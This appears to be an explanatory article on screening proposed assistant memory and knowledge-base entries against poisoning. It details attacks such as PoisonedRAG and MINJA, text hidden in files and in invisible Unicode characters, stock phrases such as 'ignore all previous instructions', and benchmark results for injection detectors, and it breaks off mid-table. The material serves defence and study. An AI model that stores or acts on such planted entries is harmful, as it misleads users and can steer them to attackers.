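# Screening Proposed Memory and Knowledge-Base Entries Before They Are Stored

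## What is screened, and where the check sits

A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, starts each conversation with no record of earlier ones. Assistants built on LLMs make up for this with stored text. Some keep an assistant memory, which holds notes on a user's preferences, past tasks and working procedures that the software reads back in later sessions. Others search a knowledge base, a collection of documents, for material to answer from, and many assistants do both.

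A model tends to accept entries retrieved from its memory or knowledge base as background, so an attacker who gets one entry stored can affect many later answers. Security researchers call this poisoning. Screening tries to catch poisoned text while it is still a candidate entry, which is text that a user, a program or the assistant has proposed for storage but the system has not yet stored. A screener is any automated check that decides whether to store, hold or refuse a candidate. It can range from a few text patterns to a second language model that reads every candidate.

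Poisoning is closely related to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or email that an assistant will read. David Kasabji of the company Conscia told O'Flaherty (*What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, 2026) that an injection typically loses its effect when the conversation ends, while memory poisoning "goes after what the assistant is allowed to remember afterwards". The harm may come weeks later, in a conversation that doesn't involve the attacker.

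### Document collections and personal memories

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means answering a question by first fetching the most relevant stored passages and giving them to the model along with the question. The operator cuts the documents into segments beforehand, as *Chain-of-Memory* (2026) describes. An encoder, itself a trained model, then turns each segment into an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the text, so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. When a question Q arrives, the system embeds it too and scores every passage T. In the notation of Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, the score is

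S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))

where f_Q and f_T are the encoders for questions and passages (sometimes one and the same) and Sim is a measure of closeness, such as the dot product of the two lists. The k passages with the highest scores, the top-k, go to the model as context. Zou and colleagues used k = 5 by default, on collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million passages. Nothing in the formula measures whether a passage is true or who wrote it.

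Assistant memory often runs on the same machinery, but its entries are created differently. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which an LLM reads each new pair of messages, together with a running summary and some recent messages, and extracts a short list of candidate facts. For each fact, the system fetches the ten most similar memories, and the LLM chooses whether to add the fact, update an existing memory with it, delete a memory that it contradicts, or change nothing. The delete option matters for screening because a false candidate can cause a true memory to be deleted, as well as be stored itself.

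Memory entries differ from document collections in three ways that affect how a check is built. First, memory entries are short, and a sentence of ten words gives a statistical test little text to analyze. The agent HERMES keeps 2,200 characters of notes and 1,375 characters of user profile in total, according to Nous Research's *Persistent Memory*. Second, a personal memory usually serves one user, whose preferences no outside source can confirm, whereas a document collection serves many people and often holds other passages on the same subject for comparison. Third, memory changes after almost any conversation, so the check must be quick and use little compute, while an operator who loads documents in bulk can use a slower one.

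Knowledge bases and agent memory overlap. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes static outside sources from a store that grows from the agent's own interactions, then lists systems that fit both descriptions. A team wiki that an agent reads and edits would have the problems of both.

### One text, from inbox to answer

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, give the example of a network guide in which one sentence describes re-entering login details at an outside web address as standard procedure for staying on the WiFi. Suppose the guide arrives by email and the user asks the assistant to summarize it.

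The guide enters the model's context window, the text the model works on at one time, alongside the user's request. A check on this raw input can use more evidence than any later check, including the whole document, the sender, the formatting and any hidden text. But it also has to process more harmless text than later checks do, and nothing yet marks which sentence will be stored.

Next the assistant, or a separate program that manages its memory, writes a short note saying that WiFi users re-enter their details at that address. A check on the extracted entry examines the text that later sessions will read, but the entry no longer includes the sender or the rest of the guide unless the system deliberately attaches them. In long sessions, the model also condenses the history into a summary of a few lines, where a claim from an attachment can be worded like one the user made. A check at this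 point has to compare the summary with its sources, because the summary alone looks fine.

Weeks later the user asks why the WiFi keeps dropping. The note scores high on similarity, the system adds it to the context, and the assistant sends the user to the attacker's page. A check at retrieval can still prevent this. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes one in which an LLM judge examines each retrieved memory against the current request and keeps a memory that contains a directive only if its source is trusted. The design also includes a policy on what the agent may save. Another check can run just before an action, such as sending a file.

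*The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) compares write-time and read-time filters. The write-time filter judged each conversational turn once, using the whole turn and the speaker's identity. The read-time filter received only the short extracted string, without the question or the original turn. It also judged the same memory again at every retrieval, so a mistaken distrust could recur across many answers. The missing context was a result of that particular design, since the retrieval screen in *When Agents Remember Too Much* does receive the current request, but any check at retrieval involves repeated judgments.

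The write-time check is still not sufficient. *MemPoison* (2026) reports that such checks can often stop plainly harmful records, but miss harm that appears only when several entries combine or when a later event triggers one. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, note that systems such as Mem0 write memories in a separate process, on its own schedule, after the assistant has already taken in the hostile document. A filter on the live conversation does not cover that process, so it needs its own check between the memory manager and the database. Stored entries also change after they pass the check. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, warn that when a system distills a poisoned entry into a general lesson, the lesson may gain retrieval priority and appear more authoritative, which is a reason to treat each rewrite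 as a new candidate entry.

### Four ways into memory

Dash and colleagues sort memory writes into four channels, according to what sets off the write and what determines the wording.

- Direct command: a text tells the agent to remember something, and the agent stores it as told.
- Standing policy: the system prompt, the operator's fixed instructions to the model, says to save whatever seems relevant or important, and the model judges what qualifies.
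- Compaction: the session ends or reaches a length limit, and the model condenses the history into memory.
- Experience turned into procedure: the agent finishes a task and saves the steps as a skill to reuse.

Only the direct command carries the attacker's wording into the store more or less intact. In the other cases the model writes the entry, so a screener checking it sees the model's wording, and whatever was odd about the original may be gone. Procedures probably deserve the strictest screening because they direct what the agent does, whereas a false fact informs a later answer. HERMES also revises its skills after use and, according to Dash and colleagues, treats any step that ran without an error as validated, which entrenches a planted step a little further each time.

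### Strong and weak signals

The same authors divide attacks by whether the raw text reveals them. A strong-signal attack carries visible marks such as commands, as when a web page tells the agent to remember, for future sessions, that the user prefers to skip 2FA (two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login). A weak-signal attack, such as the WiFi sentence, reads like ordinary content. That sentence contains no command or odd phrasing, and the agent saves it because it looks like the kind of useful fact the standing policy covers. If the address were the company's real login page, the sentence would be a good entry. Style can't distinguish the two versions, so the evidence has to come from outside the sentence: who sent it, who owns the address and what other documents contain. All four prompt-injection detectors that Dash and colleagues tried caught more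 of the strong-signal attacks than of the weak-signal ones.

To measure how often such text gets in, they built a benchmark of 3,240 attack cases and 2,997 harmless ones. They ran the attacks on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both with default settings and the same model, GPT-OSS-120B. After each session, an LLM judge searched the agent's memory for the planted directive or a paraphrase of it. In a new session, they then gave the agent a related request to see whether the stored entry changed its behavior.

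| Attack, by what the text does | Signal | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: used, if stored | HERMES: stored | HERMES: used, if stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands the agent to remember | Strong | 18.25% | 44.23% | 42.67% | 86.33% |
| Commands it once the user agrees to something | Strong | 67.89% | 13.79% | 76.00% | 92.76% |
| Repeats a claim so that it survives compaction | Strong | 45.10% | 11.31% | 85.17% | 69.86% |
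| States a plausible false fact | Weak | 8.33% | 5.93% | 64.50% | 42.12% |
| Reports an invented past success | Weak | 31.67% | 11.72% | 73.33% | 35.45% |
| Slips a step into a reusable procedure | Weak | does not apply | does not apply | 58.33% | 61.67% |
| Average | | 34.25% | 17.40% | 66.67% | 64.70% |

Malicious writes succeeded 34.25% of the time on OpenClaw and 66.67% on HERMES. Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to HERMES storing more freely, because its standing policy is more permissive and its small memory reaches the compaction threshold sooner. The gap in later use was even larger. They attribute it to HERMES loading its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw retrieves entries only when the agent calls a search tool.

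Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all attempts that changed later behavior. On OpenClaw, the conditional command got into memory nearly four times as often as the plain one, but the two changed later behavior at similar rates, about 9% and 8% of attempts. Averaged over attack classes, roughly 5% of attempts on OpenClaw changed later behavior, against roughly 43% on HERMES. This is an eightfold difference between the two systems, compared with a twofold difference at storage.

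The two agents differ in several settings at once, so the experiment cannot show how much each setting contributes, and it covers a single model. For email, Slack and web pages, the benchmark also supplied the hostile text as a labeled block with a warning to treat it as untrusted, whereas a deployed agent would fetch the text through a tool and might get no such warning. Still, with no added detector on either agent, OpenClaw stored 8.33% of the plausible false facts and HERMES stored 64.50%, so what an agent will save matters even without a screener. Operators have some control over this, since Nous Research's *Which File Does What?* lists a write-approval setting among HERMES's memory features.

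### Two reference attacks

Much of the research on screening tests against one of two attacks, PoisonedRAG for document collections and MINJA for agent memory.

In PoisonedRAG, the attacker picks a question and a wrong answer for it. Zou and colleagues reason that the attack works only if the search fetches a planted passage and the model gives the wrong answer after reading it. Each passage therefore has two parts, one that closely resembles the question and one that states the false claim in ordinary prose. With five such passages per question in a collection of 2.7 million, a RAG system built on Google's PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer to 97% of 100 test questions.

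They also tested each part alone. On that collection, drawn from Wikipedia, the question-like text succeeded 3% of the time. The false claim succeeded only 69% of the time because the search missed about half of the claim-only passages. On HotpotQA, another question set built on Wikipedia, the claim alone succeeded 100% of the time. So a screener that relies on spotting the question-like part can miss attacks that succeed without it.

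With five passages planted and five retrieved, the attacker can fill the entire context. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) mainly objects that PoisonedRAG works only when the retrieved texts include more planted texts than texts with the correct answer.

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that needs no write access. It targets agents that save past questions together with their own reasoning and consult these records as worked examples. The attacker is an ordinary user who wants, say, every question about one patient to draw on another patient's file. The attacker adds a remark to the queries that leads the agent to write this redirection into its reasoning, and shortens the remark over successive queries. The agent keeps repeating the redirection because it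 follows the records already in memory. The result is a record with a normal-looking question and corrupted reasoning. Because the agent wrote that reasoning itself, a screener that trusts the agent's output will let the record through.

Across three agents and four datasets, 98.2% of injections succeeded, and 76.8% of later test questions about the victim triggered the malicious reasoning. Both results depend on all users sharing one memory. Dong and colleagues argue that such sharing is common and that, where memory is not shared, an attacker could take over an account. Dash and colleagues exclude shared stores from their study.

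The second figure also depends on what else the memory holds. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the attack on a medical-records agent, first with an empty memory and then with six honest records in place, two of them about the targeted patient. With GPT-4o-mini, the honest records reduced attack success from 62% to 6.67% and injection from 100% to 26.67%. With Llama-3.1-8B, attack success fell from 52.94% to zero even though injection stayed at 99.95%, because the model followed the honest records instead of the poisoned ones. This was a small experiment with a single pair of patients. In Dong and colleagues' own tests, however, raising the number of harmless queries from 25 to 100 cut attack success from 68.9% to 31.1% on one medical dataset, but success stayed above 80% on another and on a shopping task. A well-filled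 memory therefore sometimes weakens the attack, but a new deployment does not have one.

### What the percentages count

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts that reach a stated goal, but that goal varies between papers.

| Work | Name of the rate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Dash and colleagues | Attack success rate | Attempts that left the planted directive in memory |
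| Dash and colleagues | Retrieval success rate | Of those, the share that changed a later session |
| Dong and colleagues | Injection success rate | Attack queries for which the agent produced the malicious reasoning |
| Dong and colleagues | Attack success rate | Later victim questions that drew out that reasoning |
| Zou and colleagues | Attack success rate | Target questions that got the attacker's answer |
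| Pulipaka and colleagues | Adversarial usage rate | Sessions with the poisoned memory in context in which it affected behavior |

Dash and colleagues' 66.67% is a rate of storage, while Zou and colleagues' 97% is a rate of changed behavior, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

Some success rates count only cases where an earlier step of the attack has already succeeded, and Lin and colleagues caution against reading them as end-to-end figures. The two can differ widely, as Pulipaka and colleagues found when they hid instructions in documents to make an assistant store a false memory about its user. When the goal was to alter the assistant's actions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the false memory through its own memory tool in only 6.5% of attempts. When the researchers placed such a memory in its context themselves, the model acted on it in 60% of related tasks. Quoting only the 60%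 would make a fairly resistant model look highly vulnerable. Across the six models tested, with a separate memory manager choosing which memories to fetch, attacks meant to alter actions had end-to-end success rates of 3.0% to 66.0% on related tasks.

Screeners have two rates of their own. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of poisoned entries that the screener flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless entries that it flags:

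TPR = flagged poisoned entries / all poisoned entries

FPR = flagged harmless entries / all harmless entries

Neither converts directly into an attack success rate (ASR). If PoisonedRAG needs a majority among the fetched passages, a screener that stops three of the five may defeat the attack even though it misses the other two. But an agent like HERMES reads its whole memory at the start of every session, so even a single missed entry reaches the model every time.

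## Removing hidden text and invisible characters

Every other check on a candidate entry takes text as input, so an operator first has to decide which text to check. The text a document shows on screen can differ from the text that software extracts from it for a language model, and a string can contain a message written in invisible characters. If the screener checks one version and the database stores another, passing the check guarantees nothing about what the model will later read.

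The clean-up works best on the raw input, because once an assistant has condensed a page into a note, a claim taken from white-on-white text looks like any other.

### Text that the page does not display

The simplest methods use styling to hide text. *PhantomLint* (2025) lists white text on a white page, letters of tiny or zero size, text with zero opacity, and text outside the area that a PDF viewer shows. In PDFs, text rendering mode 3 gives letters neither fill nor outline, so the text is invisible but a reader can still select it. Web pages allow the same methods through style sheets. They also contain text that most visitors never see, in code comments, image descriptions (alt text) and ARIA labels, which screen-reading software uses to describe a page to blind people.

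Office files can also contain hidden text. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, tested ten widely used extractors, the programs that turn a file into plain text. Li found 19 places where the default view hides text but at least one extractor includes it, such as speaker notes, hidden spreadsheet rows and Word text with the "hidden" property. In one test, a compliance report contained hidden text that falsely claimed a security certification, but no instruction to the model. Five of eight chat assistants and coding agents adopted the false claim in all ten trials.

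Whether hidden text gets through depends mostly on the extractor. *Beyond the Editing Canvas* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) tested 13 extraction tools on 21 constructions that make an Office file's text differ from what it displays. The two broadest tools, markitdown and Apache Tika, output the planted text in 17 and 16 of the 21 cases, while python-docx did so in one of the eight Word cases. Three Claude models of different capability, all given text by the same extractors, exposed the planted text in the same 16 cases. A stronger model therefore doesn't solve the problem, and switching to a more thorough extractor may let in more hidden text.

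An extractor's output can differ from what a reader sees even when the file has no hidden text. Excel can display $1,000 for a cell that stores 1,000,000, and six of the seven spreadsheet extractors in Li's tests output the larger number. Extractors that process only the body of a Word file also drop visible text, such as a footer giving a pump's maximum safe pressure. A knowledge base built from this output can hold wrong or incomplete facts even if it contains no sentence that a screener could object to.

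### Characters with no visible shape

Unicode, the standard behind nearly all modern text, gives every character a number called a code point. Capital A, for example, is U+0041, with the number written in base 16. Some code points have no shape of their own and are used to adjust neighboring characters or carry extra information.

Tag characters, the simplest case, are an invisible copy of the basic English character set. Adding E0000 to a character's code point gives its invisible version, so A (U+0041) becomes U+E0041. A whole sentence written in tag characters can follow a visible word without changing how the page looks. A filter can recover the message by subtracting E0000 from each tag character's code point.

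Zero-width characters normally mark word boundaries or control how letters join. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) used one to represent 0 and another to represent 1, with eight for each letter, so a 12-character message took 96 invisible characters. Variation selectors specify which form of the preceding character to display. According to *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models* (2025), Unicode has 256 of them (U+FE00 to U+FE0F and U+E0100 to U+E01EF), and adding one after an ordinary letter makes no visible difference.

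Direction controls, such as the right-to-left override U+202E, change the order in which characters appear on screen. They mainly mislead human reviewers, because the model receives the characters in their stored order. Look-alike letters are visible but misleading. The Cyrillic а (U+0430) looks the same as the Latin a (U+0061), so a web address containing it can pass for a familiar one.

Graves tested whether five models from OpenAI and Anthropic would follow invisible instructions to give a different answer to trivia questions, collecting 8,308 responses. With no code-running tool and no hint that a hidden message existed, no model followed the instructions in more than 1.1% of cases. With a tool but no hint, the models followed them in 0 to 11% of cases. When the system prompt also named the code points, Claude Opus 4 followed every instruction encoded in tag characters. GPT-5.2 followed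 almost none of those, but followed about 70% of the instructions encoded in zero-width characters.

An attacker who controls only a stored document can't write the system prompt, so the low figures are more relevant to poisoning. Invisible characters can still do harm, because a single zero-width character inside a word defeats a filter that searches for that word, while the word still looks normal.

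### The clean-up, in order

The first step is to decode the input fully. The Unicode Consortium warns that converting between encodings raises its own security issues. Web pages can also contain characters written as numeric codes, which a filter will miss unless the software decodes them first.

The next step is to extract the visible text. One method renders the page as an image and has a model transcribe it, but this is slow. Li's tool, Prism, instead uses the file's markup to work out what an Office program would show, and renders only where the markup isn't enough to tell, as with overlapping text boxes. The markup stage takes about 0.5 milliseconds per document, and the rendering stage about 12 seconds. An operator loading documents in bulk may accept the longer wait, but nearly every presentation needs rendering.

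Li tried the markup stage on 28 additional attack files. Three models gave misled answers in all 84 trials with ordinary extraction and in none with Prism's text. However, text in 0.5-point type got past both the markup stage and a renderer that used the PDF's text layer instead of the image. Li had not yet tested the image-reading version on such text.

The third step is normalization, which converts different encodings of the same character to one form. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines two relevant forms, NFC and NFKC. NFC merges only sequences that should look identical, such as an accented letter stored as one code point or as two. NFKC also removes differences of style, turning full-width letters into ordinary ones and ¼ into 1/4. It flattens superscripts too, so 10⁹ becomes 109. According to the standard, NFKC "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary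 text", and the Unicode Consortium describes it on another page as a tool for loose matching. It is sensible to store the NFC text and run word filters on both that text and a temporary NFKC copy.

Neither form removes zero-width characters, tags or variation selectors, so the software has to strip or flag them separately. Judging by eye which characters are invisible is unreliable. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) found 130 of Unicode's 235 control and format characters invisible in a terminal, a text document and a CSV file, but warned that the result depends on the setting. Variation selectors are neither control nor format characters, so a filter built on those two categories would miss them. Unicode's "default ignorable" property covers them and is a better starting point.

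Removing every character with that property would damage legitimate text. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) gives the example of a Persian word that means "names of" without a zero-width non-joiner and "a letter" with one. A Malayalam word for eyewitness is misspelled without the same character, and the Sinhala name of Sri Lanka needs a zero-width joiner to display correctly. Many emoji also use joiners, as Graves notes. The flag emoji for England, Scotland and Wales use tag characters, which a proposal to the Unicode Consortium spells out as gbeng, gbsct and gbwls.

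| Characters | Honest use | Workable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-width joiners and non-joiners | Persian, several South Asian scripts, emoji | Keep single ones where the script or emoji needs them; flag long runs |
| Tag characters | Three flag emoji | Keep those exact sequences; hold the entry for anything else |
| Variation selectors | Alternative forms of some characters | Keep one after a character that has such a form; flag runs |
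| Direction controls | Mixed left-to-right and right-to-left text | Keep simple direction marks; flag overrides |
| Look-alike letters | Any text in Cyrillic, Greek and other scripts | Compare, never replace |

The rule for tags lists only the three flags because the general definition is too loose. The Unicode Consortium defined an emoji tag sequence as an emoji, one or more tag characters and a closing tag, so a hidden sentence of any length could fit the definition. *Unicode Security Mechanisms* sets out the exact contexts in which software should permit joiners, but these are meant for names and addresses. In ordinary prose, a joiner outside those contexts is a reason to examine the entry more closely, but not enough to refuse it.

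Software can detect look-alikes by comparing "skeletons", which the same standard describes. It makes a skeleton by decomposing accented characters, dropping invisible ones and replacing each remaining character with a representative of its look-alike group. If an address in a candidate entry has the same skeleton as one the user already trusts but different code points, it is probably an imitation. The skeleton is unfit for storage because it can alter the content. In the standard's example, the digit 1 becomes a lower-case l, which would ruin a phone number. NFKC cannot replace the look-alike table because the two map 31 characters differently (paultendo, *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*). The comparison also needs a list of trusted names, because many legitimate Latin and Cyrillic words have a look-alike in the other script.

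Last, the database must store exactly the string that passed. A developer can easily send the cleaned copy to the classifier but save the original, or normalize the text again after the check. Normalizing again can create a command that wasn't there during the check, for instance when NFKC turns full-width letters, which a word filter didn't recognize, into plain ones. One safeguard is to hash the checked text and have the database refuse any entry that doesn't match the hash. The embedding should come from the same string. Joining two normalized strings can produce an unnormalized one, so a memory manager that merges a new fact into an old entry has to clean the result again.

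### Deleting or flagging

Silently deleting hidden text produces a clean entry without interrupting anyone, but it also discards evidence. Someone who hides a command in a document may well have written the visible text for the same purpose, and once the command is deleted, the rest of the document no longer looks suspicious.

Some kinds of hidden text are stronger evidence of an attack than others. In Li's sample of 2,229 real Office files, 71% of presentations had speaker notes and 7% of Word documents contained hidden text. If one Word document in 1,000 carried a planted hidden sentence, an alarm on all hidden text would flag about 70 harmless files for every attack. Tag characters that spell out an English sentence are stronger evidence, because there is almost no legitimate reason to put them in a document.

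Detectors work better when they check both for signs that text is hidden and for suspicious wording than when they check for either alone. In *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) generated 29,322 one-page PDFs, a third of them with hidden instructions, and tested several detectors on a held-out set of 2,919. PromptGuard, a classifier that received only the extracted text, caught 25.2% of the attacks. Detectors that used only the file's structure were also weak. A detector that used both caught 971 of 973 attacks and wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless files (4%).

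These figures come from synthetic files that one generator produced, and the test included no adaptive attackers. The combined detector also did badly on acrostics, which spell a message through the placement of letters. When the researchers left acrostics out of training, it scored the poisoned file above its harmless twin in only 42.4% of pairs, below the 50% expected by chance. Still, the main result supports stripping the hidden text from the version to be stored and attaching a record of what it said and how the author hid it, so that later checks can use both.

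### What filters achieve on web pages

In *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, Guo and Wei (2026) measured the effect of clean-up on a RAG system. They built 6,200 pages in the style of social media, with the planted instruction hidden in about half and visible in the rest. The success rates below measure how often a model followed the instruction when answering a question.

| Where the instruction sat | No filter | HTML clean-up | Unicode clean-up | All defenses |
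|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden spans | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
| Off-screen text | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 4.6% |
| Alt text | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| ARIA labels | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
| Zero-width characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |

Each filter worked only against the hiding method it was designed for, and neither did much against text hidden in ARIA labels. The last column also includes a prompt that made the model cite a retrieved passage for every sentence, so its results can't be attributed to clean-up alone. HTML clean-up added 31 milliseconds to a median response time of about one second, and Unicode clean-up added 5. Together, they slightly lowered the quality of search results.

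Guo and Wei compared fixed instructions with instructions adapted to the defenses on 2,350 real web pages. Adaptation raised the success rate from 12.0% to 15.8% against HTML clean-up, and from 4.3% to 5.4% against all defenses. Among the attacks that still succeeded, 31% used look-alike or zero-width characters inside blocks of program code, which normalization can leave unchanged.

### The travel-support scenario

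A scenario from the security company Forcepoint shows how hidden web text could become a memory. In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, Faizan imagines a page about travel disruption with a concealed paragraph near the bottom. The paragraph contains a claim that "ABC Travel Support" is the official emergency booking provider and an instruction for the assistant to remember this. The text extractor keeps both hidden and visible text, and the assistant stores the claim as a useful fact. When the user's flight is canceled a month later, the assistant recommends the fake provider.

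TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reported the scenario on 9 August 2026. The case is constructed, and Faizan calls it "a concept, not a full-fledged attack scenario". The accompanying program is designed to look for the planted phrases, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how often the attack succeeds. Google and Forcepoint have found planted instructions on live websites, ranging from pranks to malicious attempts, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

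Faizan proposes scoring each memory on five signals, including its source, wording such as "from now on", and conflict with earlier entries. None of these signals indicates whether the text was visible, because the extractor has already discarded that information. Extracting only the visible text would have removed the hidden paragraph before scoring.

The attacker could respond by printing the paragraph in the page's normal type. The displayed and extracted text would match, every character would be ordinary, and the clean-up would leave the claim unchanged. In Guo and Wei's tests, 49% of the attacks that survived the defenses were plainly visible commands. A weak-signal attack, such as a statement that ABC Travel Support handles emergency bookings, contains no command at all.

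## Telling planted instructions from a user's own preferences

Once the text is clean, a screener can examine its wording. Most tools for this come from work on prompt injection and look for instructions addressed to the assistant. This works less well for memory, because many of the entries a user wants stored are instructions, and many poisoned entries aren't phrased that way.

### Keyword rules and trained classifiers

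The simplest screener checks entries against a list of patterns. Dash and colleagues list the phrases that attackers commonly use to get text stored: verbs such as "remember" and "save", mentions of memory, claims about what "the user prefers", and words of duration such as "always" and "from now on". A rule that searches for these phrases needs no training data, and an operator can see at once why it flagged an entry. But honest users write the same phrases when they want the assistant to remember something, and attackers can avoid them by paraphrasing.

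A trained classifier learns from labeled examples instead. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a neural network converts them into a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the text is to be an injection. The software flags any text that scores above a threshold set by the operator. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) built the classifier now called PIGuard by training a small language model on 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 injections, mostly from public datasets. They also added generated examples in 17 formats, such as emails, tables and log files. PIGuard takes about 15 milliseconds per text. It reads at most 512 tokens, a few hundred words, so an operator must split longer documents.

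A classifier recognizes injections based on the examples it was trained on, and many known injections contain stock phrases. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) attacked an assistant running on GPT-4o with instructions hidden in the data it read, and tried PromptGuard, the classifier from the PDF tests, as a defense. PromptGuard made almost no difference against plainly worded instructions, which succeeded 34.4% of the time without it and 33.8% with it. When the attack also included a demand to ignore all previous instructions, PromptGuard reduced the success rate from 38.6% to 0.1%.

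CommandSans (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) is trained to mark, token by token, any instruction addressed to an AI, whether or not it is malicious, and to leave instructions to people alone. The software then deletes what it marked. In one training example, an email tells its recipient to post an application and make a payment, and those steps stay unmarked, but a note to the recipient's AI email assistant is marked. Das and colleagues prefer deletion to blocking because blocking prevented GPT-4o from completing most tasks on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which assistants handle email, banking and travel while attackers plant instructions in the data. With no attack present, a detector that blocked suspicious data cut the share of tasks GPT-4o completed from 69% to 7%, while the share with CommandSans was 74%.

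Wang and colleagues built DataFilter, which removes injected instructions from text. It uses the user's current task to help decide what to keep. An earlier version, trained without the task, stopped every attack on AgentDojo by deleting every sentence that looked like an instruction, including harmless ones. Such a filter would delete everything in one AgentDojo email, which is a list of things to do that week.

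*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) needs no training. It prompts an ordinary LLM to quote any injection it finds in a text, then deletes the quoted words. On AgentDojo, PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 missed 0.13% of the contaminated texts and flagged 0.56% of the clean ones.

| Detector | What it takes in | Model size (parameters) | What it puts out |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | The text | 86 million | One score for the whole text |
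| CommandSans | The text | 279 million | A mark on each token that belongs to an instruction to an AI |
| DataFilter | The text and the user's current task | 8 billion | A cleaned copy |
| PromptArmor | The text and a written prompt | Any LLM; 70 billion in the test below | Yes or no, and the words to delete |

None of the four was designed for memory. The mismatch is clearest in DataFilter, which keeps text relevant to the current task, while a memory is used in later ones. If the user asks for a summary of the WiFi guide, the sentence about re-entering login details is relevant to the summary, so it meets the filter's criterion for keeping text.

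### The detectors on memory poisoning

Dash and colleagues tested all four with the benchmark they used on OpenClaw and HERMES. Its attack cases cover seven settings, including email, web browsing and calendars. Each class of attack has 600 cases, except planted procedure steps, which has 240. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote the attack cases from templates that fixed the class, the setting and the attacker's goal, such as stealing credentials or getting around a login check. Some of the harmless cases contain nothing worth saving, and others contain something the assistant should save. The second kind matters most for a screener, because a false alarm there keeps a useful memory from being stored.

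The detectors read the incoming text, not the note the assistant would later write from it. Except for DataFilter's rates by signal strength, the published rates are consistent with a test on about 300 attacks (180 strong-signal, 120 weak-signal) and 300 harmless texts, not the full benchmark, which is about ten times as large.

| Detector | True positive rate | False positive rate | Strong-signal attacks caught | Weak-signal attacks caught |
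|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.33% | 0.33% | 51.67% | 18.34% |
| DataFilter | 23.00% | 53.33% | 28.86% | 10.74% |
| CommandSans | 52.33% | 45.00% | 68.33% | 28.34% |
| PromptArmor | 67.67% | 1.00% | 84.44% | 42.50% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 47.67% | 5.33% | 48.33% | 46.66% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 61.00% | 8.67% | 72.78% | 43.33% |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 61.60% | 2.67% | 74.45% | 42.34% |

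DataFilter flagged harmless texts more than twice as often as poisoned ones, so relying on its flags would be worse than ignoring them. CommandSans did little better before retraining. It was probably working as intended, because it marks instructions to an AI, and texts that an assistant should save from are likely to contain some.

PromptArmor performed best by a wide margin. Its rates correspond to catching 203 of 300 attacks and wrongly flagging three of 300 harmless texts. Of the 97 attacks it missed, 69 were weak-signal. It did far worse here than on AgentDojo, where its score was near-perfect, and the choice of model is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Dash and colleagues ran PromptArmor on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct instead of GPT-4.1, but in Shi and colleagues' tests even a model with 32 billion parameters made almost no errors on AgentDojo. The same Llama model generated the attack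 cases, which could have shifted PromptArmor's score in either direction.

Retraining on memory-poisoning data produced mixed results. CommandSans improved the most, catching more attacks with far fewer false alarms. PromptArmor got worse on strong-signal attacks and no better on weak-signal ones. Dash and colleagues credit the retrained PIGuard with the best balance between strong and weak signals, but that balance came partly from catching fewer strong-signal attacks. PIGuard's detections rose from 22 to 56 of the 120 weak-signal attacks and fell from 93 to 87 of the 180 strong-signal ones, while its false alarms rose from one to 16.

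Dash and colleagues conclude that the weakness is structural, because a weak-signal attack looks like legitimate content. PIGuard's gain on weak signals is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. Either plausible false facts do have some detectable regularity, or the classifier learned patterns specific to the templates and the model that filled them in. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but in the second case the gain would vanish against attacks that a person wrote.

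For document collections, the prospects of these detectors are worse still, because a PoisonedRAG passage needs no instruction at all.

### Harmless text with suspicious words

Classifiers that learn from attacks also learn the vocabulary of attacks, and some of them flag any text that shares it. Li and Liu call this over-defense. To measure it, they ranked words by frequency in a harmless collection and in a collection of injections, and computed for each word w

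Δr(w) = R_b(w) − R_m(w)

where R_b is the word's rank in the harmless collection and R_m its rank among the injections. The most frequent word has rank 1, so a large difference marks a word that is much more prominent in attacks. An LLM and three human reviewers removed irrelevant words, which left 113. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless sentences, each with one, two or three of these trigger words, and the researchers checked them by hand. The result is a test set called NotInject.

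Every sentence in NotInject is harmless, so any alarm is a false alarm. Li and Liu used separate data to measure the share of attacks caught.

| Detector | Harmless NotInject sentences flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard (2024 version) | 99.1% | 97.1% |
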